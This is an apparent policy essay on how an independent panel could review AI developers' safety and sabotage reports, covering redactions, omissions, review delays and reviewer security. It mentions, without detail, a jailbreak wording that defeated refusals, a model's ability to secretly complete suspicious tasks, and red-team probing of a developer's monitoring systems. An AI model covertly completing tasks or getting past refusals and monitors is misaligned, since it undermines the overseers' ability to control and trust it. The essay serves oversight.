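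A single passage can contain both hazardous information and information that merely embarrasses the developer. Suppose a developer redacts a paragraph about an uplift study on public safety grounds. One sentence describes wording that gets past the model's refusals, and the next reports that the refusals failed in 12 of 50 attempts. Only the first is hazardous. A reviewer who judges the paragraph as a whole would probably approve the redaction, while one who checks each sentence would restore the failure rate. Developers should therefore have to redact as little text as possible and give a separate reason for each redaction.

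Unmarked omissions are harder to catch than redactions. In March 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious tasks. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. Omitting this made the model look more dangerous, so the omission is unlikely to have been self-serving. But the public documents did not indicate that anything was missing, and METR wrote that it had not reviewed whether each such omission was appropriate.

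A board that looked only at marked redactions would also miss tests that the report never mentions. It could ask the developer to sign a statement that the report mentions every test of the relevant capability, including tests that failed or gave unwelcome results. A developer could still lie, but omitting a test would make the signed statement false, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

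### Reviews arrive after the model

Most of METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports appeared weeks after the reports themselves.

| Anthropic report | METR's review | Time after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Same day, after ten weeks of work |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 days |
| February 2026 risk report, automated research | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 days |
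| August 2026 risk report, misaligned AI | 20 October 2026 | At least 50 days |
| August 2026 risk report, automated research | 5 November 2026 | At least 66 days |

The pilot review came out on time only because Anthropic held its report until METR had finished. By then, Opus 4 had been on sale for five months. METR published its test of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before either review of the August report appeared.

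Reviews finished after a model's release can be better informed. METR wrote that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But letting the public test a model first is a poor way to find out whether it helps people make weapons.

Developers' own staff also work under severe time pressure. McCaslin and colleagues note that for some past releases, evaluators had only days or even hours to interpret results. Under their standard, each developer should report how long its team had. Reports can also be late. In 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card.

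A panel that met monthly couldn't keep up. A draft that arrived on a random day would wait 15 days on average before anyone discussed it, and several rounds of anonymous voting could add weeks more. If the developer had to wait for the panel before releasing a model, it would probably refuse to take part. Otherwise, the public would have lost interest by the time the panel gave its advice.

Developers often reuse the same tests across models, so a panel could do much of its work months before a release by reviewing the questions, scoring rubric and planned redactions once. At release, it would need to review only the new results and anything unexpected.

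For those ten, the panel needs a rule for when it misses a deadline. Automatic publication would let a developer release hazardous details by sending a long draft at the last minute, while indefinite withholding would reward a developer for answering questions slowly. A reasonable compromise is to publish the report on time, mark the disputed items as awaiting review, and name a date for the decision. Similarly, the EU Code lets a company acting in good faith give the AI Office an interim report and take up to 15 more working days to finish the full one.

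Reviewers also work faster if they already know the company. A METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic's monitoring systems in early 2026, looking for weaknesses, and METR did similar work at OpenAI later that year with a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Someone with that experience can start on a new report without first learning how the company runs its tests. But close working relationships can make a reviewer less willing to criticize, so a panel might pair a reviewer who knows the company with one who doesn't.

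Permanent reviewers would also accumulate confidential files, which would make them a target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A panel that kept unredacted biological results from several developers would be a more attractive target than any single developer. It would do better to read the files on the developers' computers and keep only its notes.
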